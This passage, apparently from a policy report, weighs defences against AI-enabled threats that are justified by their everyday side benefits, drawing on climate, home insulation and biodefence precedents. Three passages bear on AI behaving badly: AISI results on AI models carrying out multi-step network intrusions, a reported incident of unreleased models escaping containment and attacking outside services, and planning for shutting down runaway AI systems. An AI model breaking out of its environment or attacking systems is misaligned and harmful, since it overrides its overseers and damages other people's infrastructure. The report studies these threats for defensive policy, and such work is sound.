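DSIT uses this reasoning to justify a bill that extends security rules to data centres, large IT contractors and some suppliers. The four measures whose costs it could estimate add up to £1.19 billion over ten years, or about £140 million a year. Significant attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, so the bill would cover those costs by preventing about 1% of the losses, which seems easy to achieve. But it covers only some of those businesses, so it would have to prevent a larger share of their losses. DSIT also did not estimate the cost of the other eleven measures and could not express the benefits in money.

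### Plans for the day the computers stop

In July 2022 two data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas', a large group of London hospitals, failed in a heatwave. Most of the clinical computer systems went down, disrupting patient care and leading to £1.4 million of unplanned spending on technology. Paper forms and a practised plan for restoring the most urgent systems first would have helped, as they would after a cyberattack, but an intrusion detector would not.

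Recovery plans therefore pay off against more of today's threats than defences that only keep intruders out. Suppose a plan costs a hospital £100,000 a year and saves £1 million whenever its systems fail. If heat, power cuts and faulty updates like CrowdStrike's cause one such failure every eight years, the plan saves an average of £125,000 a year, without counting attacks. If ordinary criminals also bring the systems down once every 20 years, it saves another £50,000 a year.

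However, a plan made for accidents may not work against an intruder, because ransomware gangs look for backups and delete them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a study in which organisations with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than those without. Those able to recover paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for the rest. Offline copies and regular practice at restoring them probably account for much of that difference.

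The ability to work by hand is harder to maintain. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities connected their equipment to the internet and then struggled with many cyber threats. A faulty AI model at a bank might send an unnecessary fraud alert, but one that controls a water utility could cut off the water supply.

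The operators and hand valves that a utility would need if such a model failed already help it deal with broken pumps, storms and ordinary hackers. Keeping those operators will cost more as their other work disappears, so a utility that counts only today's savings may lose their skills when it depends most on software. In its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, the Institute for Security and Technology likewise expects that solutions for essential services will often come from outside cybersecurity.

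### Attackers that can try again

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from human attackers. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests how well AI models attack simulated computer networks. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network and requires 32 steps after the attacker has gained a foothold, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

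The second network, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 failed to complete it, but the later Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both networks. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. For example, six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

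The networks had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The results therefore show what can happen to a company with weak security, and are consistent with basic controls being very useful against AI attackers.

Obstacles that only slow an attacker down lose much of their value when retrying takes little effort, unless someone is monitoring for attacks. In a rough calculation that treats the 32 steps as independent, a 60% chance of finishing implies a 98.4% chance of getting through each one. If better security cut this to 95% per step, the whole attack would succeed only 19% of the time. A criminal who needed 20 hours per attempt might give up after the first failure, but software can try ten times, which would give it an 88% chance of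 succeeding at least once. If the first failure instead triggered an alarm and somebody shut the attacker out, the chance would stay at 19%.

Patching depends on time in a similar way. According to Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that drop came before AI models could attack networks on their own, so it already reduces the present payoff of slow patching. For flaws that attackers eventually use, the table shows how likely they are to start before a firm installs the patch, assuming they are equally likely to start on any given day.

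| Firm installs the patch after | Average time to attack 63 days | Average time to attack 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 18% |
| 7 days | 11% | 75% |
| 14 days | 20% | 94% |

Cafcass, an English family-court service that holds the Cyber Essentials certificate, told Pye Tait Consulting that it now installs patches within 14 days. Most attackers used to take longer than that to strike, but most are now faster, so the schedule stops only the later ones. Patching within a day would help, but a firm that installs every update immediately also installs the faulty ones, so it would need to test updates quickly or roll them out in stages.

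Defenders can use AI too. AISI had several models examine one of its own systems, and all of them found weaknesses worth fixing, including a path of five linked steps that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. Such reviews help only if someone fixes the weaknesses they find.

| Defence | Why it works today | Against many fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a service off the internet | Attackers outside can't reach it | Keeps its value |
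| Memory-safe code | The flaw is not there to find | Keeps its value for this kind of flaw |
| Calling a known number before paying | The firm chooses whom it calls | Keeps its value, even against a fake voice |
| Offline backups and manual controls | They don't depend on keeping intruders out | Keep their value if staff practise |
| Patching every two weeks | Many attackers take longer | Loses much of its value |
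| Hiding which software version a server runs | Attackers look for easy targets | Loses most of its value |
| Alarms that staff check in office hours | Intruders need days to move around | Loses most of its value |
| Being too small to be worth the effort | Skilled attackers' time is expensive | Disappears |

The scenario in the last row could make basic controls a better purchase. If cheap AI attacks doubled the medium-sized firm's risk of a significant attack to 16% a year, its expected loss would be £31,200, and controls costing £6,267 would break even by preventing 20% of that loss instead of 40%. Controls that pay off now would stop doing so only if AI attackers got past them so often that their effectiveness fell proportionally more than the number of attacks rose.

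## What happened when governments chose policies this way before?

Governments have chosen policies for their side benefits before, long enough ago that we can compare the promises with the results. The United States made "no regrets" its climate policy in the early 1990s. It has paid to insulate millions of homes, expecting lower energy bills to cover the cost. After 2001 it spent billions of dollars on defences against bioterrorism that officials said would also strengthen ordinary health services.

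### "No regrets" as a climate policy

George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" (Waldman and Hulac, 2018, *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*). State Department officials wanted to act at once. "We simply cannot wait," they wrote in February 1989, in papers later declassified and published by Wampler (2015) in *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s*.

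By 1992 the Bush administration had settled on a narrower policy. Apart from research, it would act on climate change only through measures that were "justifiable in their own right", for example because they saved energy. The IPCC later used this idea to classify options, but the administration used it to decide which ones to adopt, which makes it a required use of the test in this report's terms.

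Gray and Rivkin (1991) presented the administration's proposals in *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*, published in *Foreign Policy*. Gray was the president's legal counsel. The administration argued that scientists were still too unsure about warming to justify costly action, but that efficient lighting was worth having even if the warming turned out to be small. Officials could start with such measures and adjust them as the science improved. The programme could still be large, since a National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded in 1991 that the country could cut or offset emissions equal to 10% to 40% of the 1990 level at low cost or even a net saving.

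In June 1992 Bush signed the United Nations climate convention in Rio de Janeiro. The convention set rich countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000. His action plan followed in December. The biggest cut in emissions, about a fifth to a quarter of the total, was to come from rules on methane from landfills. Much of the rest depended on more efficient lights, motors and computers, which the government encouraged mostly through voluntary schemes. Bill Clinton then set a firm goal of returning to the 1990 level and announced nearly 50 programmes. Most were voluntary too, and his officials also expected the savings to cover the cost.

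| Source of the figure | US emissions in 2000 compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| Bush officials' 1992 forecast without the plan | 13% higher |
| Bush officials' 1992 forecast with the plan | 1.4% to 6% higher |
| Clinton officials' 1993 forecast with their plan | The same |
| Clinton officials' 1997 forecast with their plan | 13% higher |
| Outcome | About 14% higher |

Emissions ended up slightly above the level Bush's officials had expected if the government did nothing, though the programmes may still have reduced them. Between 1993 and 1997, Clinton's officials lowered their estimate of the savings from 109 million tonnes of carbon equivalent to 76 million, and raised their estimate of emissions without the plan by 157 million tonnes. The higher baseline therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the shortfall. The administration blamed unexpected economic growth and incomplete funding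 from Congress.

Growth would have mattered less if the policy had included a way to respond to it. When a government judges each measure by whether it pays for itself, total emissions are whatever is left after the measures that pass. The rule doesn't require officials to do more when emissions rise faster than expected. Clinton did have an emissions goal, but the measures he could take without new powers from Congress were much the same as his predecessor's.

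Critics say, with good evidence, that the Bush policy did little more than relabel existing activity. The 1992 plan mostly listed programmes that already existed or were already planned, and it expressly recommended no others. The administration counted 11 titles of that year's energy law as extremely important to its climate strategy, though Congress had written the law mainly in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The relabelling was even clearer in 2002, when President George W. Bush promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 18% in ten years. Three-quarters of that fall would have happened anyway, so the policy itself added 4.5 percentage points.

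It is less clear that the "no regrets" rule caused the lack of ambition. Wampler attributes the administration's retreat to growing opposition from business. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The rule may only have been a respectable way to describe the most ambitious policy that was politically possible.

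Nobody in the debate about AI defences proposes the required use as strictly as Bush applied it. But the Clinton years suggest that the sufficient use can turn into the required use without anyone deciding it should. Clinton wanted to go further but ended up with only the measures that were supposed to cost nothing. In the earlier respirator example, everybody would agree on two lots and never vote on the third.

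Progress on AI defences is also harder to measure than progress on climate policy was. Anyone could compare emissions in 2000 with those in 1990 and see that the climate policy had missed its goal. No yearly count exists of how exposed a country is to an AI-enabled attack, so a programme that stopped too early could look like a success until the attack came. A government could partly make up for this by deciding in advance how many respirators or how much vaccine capacity the AI threat would call for, and reporting the shortfall every year.

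### Two explanations for a bargain that nobody buys

If insulation and efficient motors pay for themselves, households and firms should already have bought them. Economists use the term "efficiency gap" for the difference between the purchases that look profitable and those that people make, and they explain it in two ways.

One explanation is market failure. People may not know how much insulation saves, or be unable to borrow the money for it. A landlord may have little reason to insulate when the tenant pays for the heating. Some people also give too little weight to savings that arrive years later. If these are the reasons, a subsidy or a regulation can leave people better off.

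The other explanation is that insulation is worth less than the engineers estimated. They may have left out the paperwork, the disruption and the days off work, or overstated the savings. In that case the people who didn't buy insulation were right, and a subsidy pays for something that isn't worth its price.

Few people would buy under either explanation, so finding out which is right requires measuring how much the insulation saves. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver*, measured the savings from the Weatherization Assistance Program, which has improved more than 7 million low-income homes in the United States since 1976. Contractors replace furnaces, insulate attics and walls, and seal draughts for free. The programme pays only for measures whose savings, as projected by a computer model, at least equal their cost, so every measure in the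 study had already passed a payoff test.

### The Michigan experiment

Because Fowlie and colleagues could not bar eligible households from the programme, they took about 34,000 Michigan households that appeared to qualify and randomly chose a quarter of them for a recruitment campaign. Staff made almost 7,000 home visits, sent recorded messages to 23,500 phone numbers, and later helped people with the forms. The campaign cost about $475,000. About 6% of the households chosen for it had their homes weatherized, compared with less than 1% of the others.

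The researchers compared everyone they had encouraged with everyone they hadn't, whether or not they took part. Comparing the homes that joined with those that didn't would have been misleading, because people who apply for insulation differ from people who don't. They attributed the difference in energy use to the extra 5% of homes that joined after being encouraged, and estimated that those homes cut their use by about 20%. That lowers the average for the whole encouraged group by only about 1%, so the study needed a large number of households to detect it.

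| Average for a home that joined because of the campaign | Model's projection | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year, million British thermal units | 56 | 17 |
| Value of the savings over the life of the work | $9,810 | $2,349 |
| Cost of the efficiency measures | $4,585 | $4,585 |

The two dollar values of the savings are not quite comparable because the model's projection used a discount rate of 3%, while the measured value corresponds to about 6%. At 3%, savings of $233 a year for 16 years are worth about $2,900, or 30% of the projection, which matches the ratio of the energy figures. Even without discounting, the savings total about $3,700, which is less than the cost of the work. Households that had paid for the work themselves would have earned a return of −2.3% a year.

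For society as a whole, the return was −7.8%, even after Fowlie and colleagues added the value of cleaner air and lower carbon emissions. They left out the part of a household's bill savings that is a transfer from other customers. Avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide this way cost about $200, while the government at the time estimated the damage from a ton at roughly $38.

The model probably overestimated the savings. One defence of such programmes is that people keep their homes warmer when heating becomes cheaper, so some of the benefit is comfort. But when the researchers sent staff to measure temperatures on cold days, the weatherized homes were only about 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference that could be due to chance. Allcott and Greenstone studied a different programme and found that homes saved 29% of the gas that engineers had predicted.

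The Michigan result applies to low-income homes in one cold state, and the savings would have covered the cost if energy prices had been about twice as high. Poor returns explain only part of the low uptake, because they are a weak reason to refuse free insulation. Many people probably thought the application wasn't worth the trouble. They had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the house and a social security card for everyone living there, and the wait could exceed a year.

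Market failure explains little here. The work was free, so nobody had to borrow. The campaign supplied the information, and the programme then served owner-occupiers, so no landlord was involved. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that for home retrofits "there may not be much of an efficiency gap to explain".

### Which AI defences resemble insulation

Market failure is a much better explanation for some AI defences than for others. It fits standby vaccine factories and security at hospital suppliers, where most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Basic cyber controls are more like insulation, because most of a medium-sized firm's estimated saving goes to the firm itself. The small number of certified firms is therefore some evidence that the controls cost more, or prevent less, than estimated, though it is not strong evidence, because most firms have never heard of the scheme.

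An experiment like Michigan's could test this. The government could offer free certification to randomly chosen firms, help them with the forms, and compare the insurance claims of all the firms it approached with those of the rest. This would also show how much of the reported fall in claims comes from the controls and how much from the kind of firm that signs up.

Until somebody runs such trials, the Michigan ratio gives a rough check on figures that come only from models. If standby vaccine capacity delivered 30% of its modelled extra benefit, it would still prevent about $162 billion of losses for an extra cost of $35 billion. The case for clean air is weaker. In the earlier example, the standard infection model predicts 42% fewer infections with a filter that meets the CDC's recommendation, and 30% of that is about 13%. In English care homes, a 13% reduction would justify its cost if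 preventing an infection is worth £1,000 but not if it is worth £500, and this excludes the price of a larger filter.

Inflated estimates are likely to persist because few people have a reason to check them. Fowlie and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators in 81% of the US states with substantial efficiency programmes relied on engineers' forecasts to measure savings. Hundreds of other evaluations exist, but organisations with a stake in the result often commission them. Vendors of security software and air-cleaning lamps, and ministries that have already announced a programme, have similar reasons to be optimistic.

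### Preparing for anthrax to pay for clinics

Biodefence is the closest precedent for AI defences because it involves the same agencies, many of the same measures and nearly the same promise. The argument began before the attacks of 2001. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*, President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for better defences at home, including plans for an influenza pandemic and a stockpile of medical supplies. In 2000, the journal *Public Health Reports* published an exchange on whether fears of bioterrorism were good for public health.

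In *Dual Use or Poor Excuse?* (2000), the physicians and public health researchers Cohen, Gould and Sidel asked whether "dual use", as applied to bioterrorism spending, was a euphemism for "trickle down". According to an analysis they cited, only $222 million, or 15%, of the $1.5 billion that the US federal government had set aside for bioterrorism that year went to programmes that could also strengthen ordinary public health. Much of the rest paid for activities such as military and police exercises. They also compared the few recorded bioterrorist attacks with the 5,000 Americans who died each year of food poisoning and the roughly 20,000 who died of influenza.

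Fraser and Brown replied for the association of local health officials in *Bioterrorism Preparedness and Local Public Health Agencies*. They wrote that they had defended only the $222 million that went to the CDC, not the whole $1.5 billion. In their view, ordinary threats deserved more attention but had gone without it for decades. That autumn Congress had passed a law that for the first time authorised federal money for health departments' core abilities, such as trained staff and laboratories. Fraser and Brown had no doubt that the law would not have passed without the fear of bioterrorism.

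On the figures they were discussing, each dollar in the dual-use part would have had to return $6.76 in ordinary health benefits for the whole budget to pass the co-benefit test. Fraser and Brown's part could have passed easily on its own. The two sides were therefore judging different purchases, and Fraser and Brown had the stronger argument about theirs. Their claim about Congress is also plausible, though their members stood to receive the money.

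In 2000, the critics had also called an anthrax attack a remote possibility, and the anthrax letters came a year later. In *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* (Cohen, Gould and Sidel, 2004), they replied that the spores had been linked to secret American military laboratories, so the deaths might not have happened without the research. They had warned in 2000 that work on dangerous germs raises the risk of accidents, which should be weighed against the work's benefits.

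### The smallpox campaign

After the 2001 anthrax letters, money for preparedness grew quickly and officials repeated the promise of wider benefits. Relias Media's *Investment in bioterror refueling public health* quotes the CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, as saying, "The beauty of this investment is, of course, its multifactorial benefit." In May 2005 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "dual-purpose preparedness", published as *Twenty-First Century Biological Threats* (2005).

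The most visible programme had almost no purpose beyond preparedness. In December 2002 President Bush announced that the government would vaccinate health workers against smallpox, which had not existed in nature since the 1970s. The first stage was to cover about 500,000 people, and the second as many as 10 million health and emergency workers. Officials gave several reasons, including strengthening the public health system, but the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* describes it as a preparedness programme based on national security considerations.

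The campaign had vaccinated 38,004 civilians by 25 July 2003 and added 1,575 over the following year, for a total of 39,579, or 8% of the first-stage target. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* gives these counts from the institute and notes that one other study reported a much higher number. Campaigns for health workers ended in January 2008.

Volunteers had good reasons to hesitate. Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, calculated how likely an attack would have to be for the vaccine to be worth its risks. This is a break-even probability with harm measured in serious illness instead of money.

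| Person deciding whether to be vaccinated before any attack | Assumed chance of meeting an infectious patient | Attack must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Health worker | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Member of a team that investigates outbreaks | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 16,000 |

The health worker's case assumes an attack that causes 1,000 initial infections. Even a 1-in-10 chance of such an attack would not have justified vaccination for an ordinary member of the public. Meltzer's figures support vaccinating small teams of investigators in advance, but give much weaker support to vaccinating half a million hospital staff, most of whom would probably never see an infected patient. Health workers also had no way to check the government's view of how likely an attack was, and Congress created compensation for injured volunteers only after the campaign had started.

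Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the campaign had caused several deaths and many serious illnesses, while there was no clear evidence that a threat of exposure had ever existed. The next year, the journal printed an exchange of letters on their article under the heading "Potential threats remain" (Rumm, Cohen and colleagues, 2005). That is a fair reply to the claim that preparedness was pointless, but it doesn't justify the campaign, because a real threat can still fall below the break-even point for most of the people asked to take the risk.

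Preparing for smallpox had one later benefit that hardly anyone had planned for. Smallpox vaccines also protect against mpox, a related disease. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, health services used a newer vaccine that the American government had helped develop against smallpox. That benefit came from research and stockpiling, and vaccinating hospital staff twenty years earlier contributed very little to it.

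### Where the money went

Health departments got less of the wider benefit than officials had promised, partly because much of the money came with narrow conditions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cited laboratories equipped to detect only a small number of "bioterror" agents. BioWatch, a federal network of air samplers in several cities, likewise tested for a certain category of agents. Such equipment doesn't help during an ordinary influenza season.

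New money can also replace old money. While federal spending on bioterrorism preparedness rose from about $4.3 billion in 2004 to more than $5 billion in 2005, many states cut their general public health budgets. If a state receives 100 for preparedness and cuts 60 from its own clinics, the net gain is only 40, and that 40 may be reserved for anthrax. Grants could even cost a department money. Onondaga County in New York received $458,000 for bioterrorism preparedness and, Scherr reports, spent $485,635 more than that, at the expense of other programmes, including tuberculosis.

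Markowitz and Rosner, in a report on the states for the Milbank Memorial Fund, blame the states' financial crises and Washington's shift of attention to smallpox and the war in Iraq for reducing the early potential to improve both preparedness and general health services. The states' revenues had collapsed, so they might have cut their clinics even without federal grants. It is therefore unclear how much damage preparedness itself did. Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002) warned in *Bioterrorism Preparedness* that preparedness could undermine the prevention of other serious threats, which goes further than this evidence allows.

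Later budget studies seem to give a much more favourable picture, but they measure something different from the 15% that Cohen and colleagues reported for 2000. The Center for Biosecurity, a research group then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, separated federal programmes with a purely biodefence purpose from those that also had other goals. In the budgets of the early 2010s, only about a tenth of the civilian money went to the purely biodefence programmes. However, these studies label a whole programme as serving several goals if any part of it does, so a laboratory that spends 90% of its budget on anthrax and 10% on influenza would count entirely as multi-purpose. Neither the 15% nor the later figure measures how much ordinary illness the spending prevented, which the co-benefit test needs.

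Some of the investment was useful outside its original purpose. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government sent out tens of millions of respirators from the national stockpile. But it did not replace most of them before Covid-19, so it had far fewer to distribute when the need was greater.

Today's proposals for AI defences avoid some of these mistakes. The metagenomic sequencing that the Institute for Progress wants would be as useful for a new strain of influenza as for an engineered germ, whereas BioWatch could detect only the germs its designers had listed. The trust fund that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose would make it harder for Congress to lose interest after two quiet years. Neither proposal would stop a state from cutting its own health budget when the federal money arrives, so a grant would need a condition that forbids it. Such conditions are common in federal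 grants, though states in a budget crisis have often asked for exemptions.

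## Which AI defences does the test screen out, and does that matter?

If a government made the co-benefit test a requirement, much as the first Bush administration did with "no regrets" in climate policy, it would drop medicines against organisms that don't exist yet, tools for checking how a rival uses its AI chips, and the part of a respirator stockpile that would be needed only in an unusually deadly pandemic. These defences fail the test for different reasons, and some are better value for money than others.

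### Medicines against mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and proteins made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, though chemists have made mirror-image DNA, proteins and some of the enzymes a cell needs.

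Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain why a mirror bacterium could be dangerous without any of the toxins that ordinary germs use. Immune cells recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, and most would not recognise a mirror germ. Viruses that kill bacteria could not reproduce in it. It would grow slowly, because most sugars in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. The evidence is indirect. For example, researchers could still detect a strand of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. Sweere works for a fund set up to address these risks, so she has an interest in the subject, but she and Cooper are open about what nobody has tested.

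Cooper and Sweere expect two existing families of antibiotics, fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides, to work against a mirror bacterium because their effect doesn't depend on handedness. Doctors already prescribe these drugs for ordinary infections, so a larger stock of them has some present payoff. Other antibiotics may be less effective. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports computer simulations in which drugs bound less tightly to the mirror versions of their targets. Mirror-image copies of existing antibiotics, and vaccines that teach the immune system to recognise mirror molecules, would be new products with no use against ordinary infections, so their N is zero.

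Their A may also be small, because the medicines might not save many people. Antibiotics normally work with the immune system. Cooper and Sweere compare infected patients with people born with either of two rare immune disorders, at least 40% of whom die despite aggressive treatment. They call controlling the bacteria in the wider environment "close to hopeless", so even patients who recovered could be infected again.

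Cooper and Sweere don't give a price for these medicines or a probability that anyone will need them, so calculating a break-even probability requires invented figures. Suppose a programme costs the United States $200 million a year, and an outbreak would kill 1% of Americans, or 3.4 million people. At $13 million per death, the loss is about $44 trillion. If the medicines saved one victim in a hundred, the programme would break even with one outbreak about every 2,200 years. If they saved one in a thousand, it would break even with one about every 220 years. The share of victims saved therefore matters as much as the probability of an outbreak, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

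Prevention looks like much better value for money. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to promise never to build mirror life and to work with China and other scientific powers on shared restraint. They would treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies". A programme of mirror-image medicines could make rivals suspicious, and some of its tools, such as enzymes that copy mirror DNA, would also help someone trying to build a mirror cell. Those effects would reduce A and might even make it negative. But an agreement not to build mirror life, though cheap and promising, fails the co-benefit test just as the expensive and doubtful countermeasures do, because it would not prevent influenza or any kind of accident that happens today.

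Mirror bacteria are also an awkward example of an AI threat, because someone who expects nothing dramatic from AI could still worry about them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that a group of scientists who raised the alarm in December 2024 thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away and would need large investment. Cooper and Sweere say it could plausibly arrive within the next few decades. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts predict that AI may help to overcome the remaining obstacles, although current models predict mirror components poorly because there is little data to train them on. The medicines fail the test because the threat is not present, whether or not AI contributes to it.

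### Checking how others use their chips

The next group of defences responds to AI systems themselves. The Institute for Progress describes several ways for one country or company to check what another does with its AI chips. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which shows roughly what kind of work it is doing. An inspector could rerun a small sample of the computations to check that they match what the owner declared. A trusted AI system could examine confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken an agreement, and then erase its memory. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such methods.

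Without them, the institute expects governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, so an agreement to slow one dangerous kind of AI research could end up halting all of it. The institute gives prices for some of the equipment, such as more than $3 million for a large rack of AI servers, but does not estimate the harm an agreement would prevent, so again there is no break-even probability.

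The same calculation can be run backwards to find how much harm the technology would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose the research costs $100 million a year, governments have a 2% chance each year of being ready to sign an agreement, and one such agreement in four would fail without the new technology. The technology then has a 0.5% chance each year of saving an agreement that would otherwise fail, so it breaks even if the agreement prevents $20 billion of harm. That is about four times the direct losses that Parametrix estimated for large American companies from CrowdStrike's faulty update. People who think that unrestrained AI research could cause a disaster would expect an agreement to prevent far more harm than that, but those who think the United States and China will never sign one would put the 2% at zero and see no payoff from the research.

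The institute's precedent is Project Vela, an American programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests that began in 1959, four years before the treaty it later helped to monitor. Vela also paid for a worldwide network of seismographs that helped geologists study earthquakes and the movement of continents. Nobody could have put a reliable figure on that benefit in 1959, so the payoff test, applied honestly, would have counted little of it. Checking chips may have by-products too, such as better ways for a bank to confirm that a cloud company keeps its data private, but banks could pay for those directly.

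### Switching off an AI service and keeping the hospital open

According to the institute, in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The co-benefit test excludes all AI threats, not just speculative ones, so it leaves out losses of this kind even though they have already happened.

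Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts possible responses by how much they disrupt. Operators can isolate a system within a single data centre. Governments can shut down networks and computing clusters. As a last resort, they can cut off electricity, which could kill a great many people by interrupting medical care, food and water. He argues that societies should prepare for the damage their own response would do, and he compares these preparations with ordinary disaster plans, which include some of the same measures.

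| Preparation | In an ordinary outage | If a government shuts down AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can work without the software | Useful | Useful |
| Reserves of food, medicines and fuel | Useful in storms and supply failures | Useful |
| A second AI supplier | Useful when one supplier fails | Little use if all advanced services stop |
| A way to disconnect the AI service and leave other systems running | Useful against intruders and faulty updates | Essential |
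| Legal powers and drills for a national shutdown | Little use | Essential |
| Robots that stop without a regular code from a human | Little use | Useful if the AI system controls robots |

Ordinary outages can justify a short plan but not necessarily a long one. In an earlier example, a hospital's recovery plan cost £100,000 a year and passed the test on accidents alone. Suppose another £80,000 a year would let the hospital work without AI for a month instead of a few days. If an ordinary failure lasts that long once in 100 years, and the longer plan then saves £3 million, the extra spending has an N of £30,000 a year. The remaining £50,000 is worth paying if the government orders a long shutdown more than about once every 60 years.

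Preparation also affects whether officials act at all. Gruetzemacher's rule is that a shutdown should do no more damage than the incident it stops. If a national shutdown would cost $50 billion without preparation and $10 billion with it, and officials always choose the smaller loss, preparation would lead them to shut down for incidents that would do between $10 billion and $50 billion in damage.

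| Harm if the AI system keeps running | Loss without preparation | Loss with preparation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion, no shutdown | $5 billion, no shutdown | None |
| $30 billion | $30 billion, no shutdown | $10 billion, shutdown | $20 billion |
| $200 billion | $50 billion, shutdown | $10 billion, shutdown | $40 billion |

Counting only the savings from cheaper shutdowns would miss the benefit in the middle row, where an unprepared country would have let the system run. But officials who find shutdowns cheap will probably also order some that turn out to be unnecessary, at $10 billion each. Gruetzemacher gives no prices for the preparations or the shutdowns, and the figures here only show how the benefit arises.

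### More respirators than ordinary pandemics justify

The last group is ordinary equipment in unusually large quantities. Reusable respirators for people who can stay at home cost $4 a year each and barely pay for themselves if pandemics are as severe as they have been historically. If every serious pandemic resembles Covid-19, each respirator makes a net loss of $3.40 a year.

An AI-enabled pandemic could change that. Suppose it killed 2% of those it infected, and people at home had a 5% chance of infection before factories caught up with demand. A respirator that halved that chance would then be worth

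0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $13 million = $6,500

to each person, and the extra stock would break even at one such pandemic in about 1,900 years. If the AI-enabled pandemic were no worse than Covid-19, the same respirator would be worth only $65 in the event, and the pandemic would have to come about once in 19 years. The argument for the extra stock is therefore an argument about severity. It assumes that AI would help people to make something much worse than nature usually produces, as well as making attacks more frequent.

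The worst cases can also require different kinds of equipment. The *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, seeks ways to cut the number of germs people inhale "by orders of magnitude". This is meant for both respiratory pandemics and a world in which mirror bacteria are everywhere in the environment. A school that wants fewer colds has no use for air that clean, and nobody today stockpiles enough filters for years of daily use.

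### What the evidence says about AI and biological attacks

All these sums depend on the value of p, and for biology one experiment has directly tested part of the question. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

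Four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the whole sequence of tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

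This is weak evidence of a small effect and good evidence against a very large one. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate near 7%, a trial would reliably detect only a rise to about 22% or more, roughly a tripling. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, or about how many more people would try if they thought AI could help them.

That uncertainty could decide whether the extra respirators are worth buying. Suppose, as a pure guess, that novices without AI have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a severe pandemic, and that AI multiplies this chance by the same factor as it multiplies success on one laboratory task. A factor of 1.4 would add 0.04 percentage points a year, slightly below the 0.05 at which the respirators break even. A factor of 2.62 would add 0.16 points, about three times the break-even level, while a factor of 0.74 would slightly reduce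 the danger. Small gains could also multiply across steps, and three gains of 1.4 would give 2.7, though the trial found no sign of this in the number of people who finished.

AI models have improved since the summer of 2025. The Institute for Progress reports that the best models have continued to improve on every biology benchmark, including those that test practical laboratory knowledge. Models can now design working virus genomes and do much better than virologists on questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed. But models already scored well on such questions when Hong and colleagues ran their trial, and the models' advantage shrank in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A new trial would cost little compared with the stockpiles and medicines whose value depends on its result.

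### Does the test send money where it is least needed?

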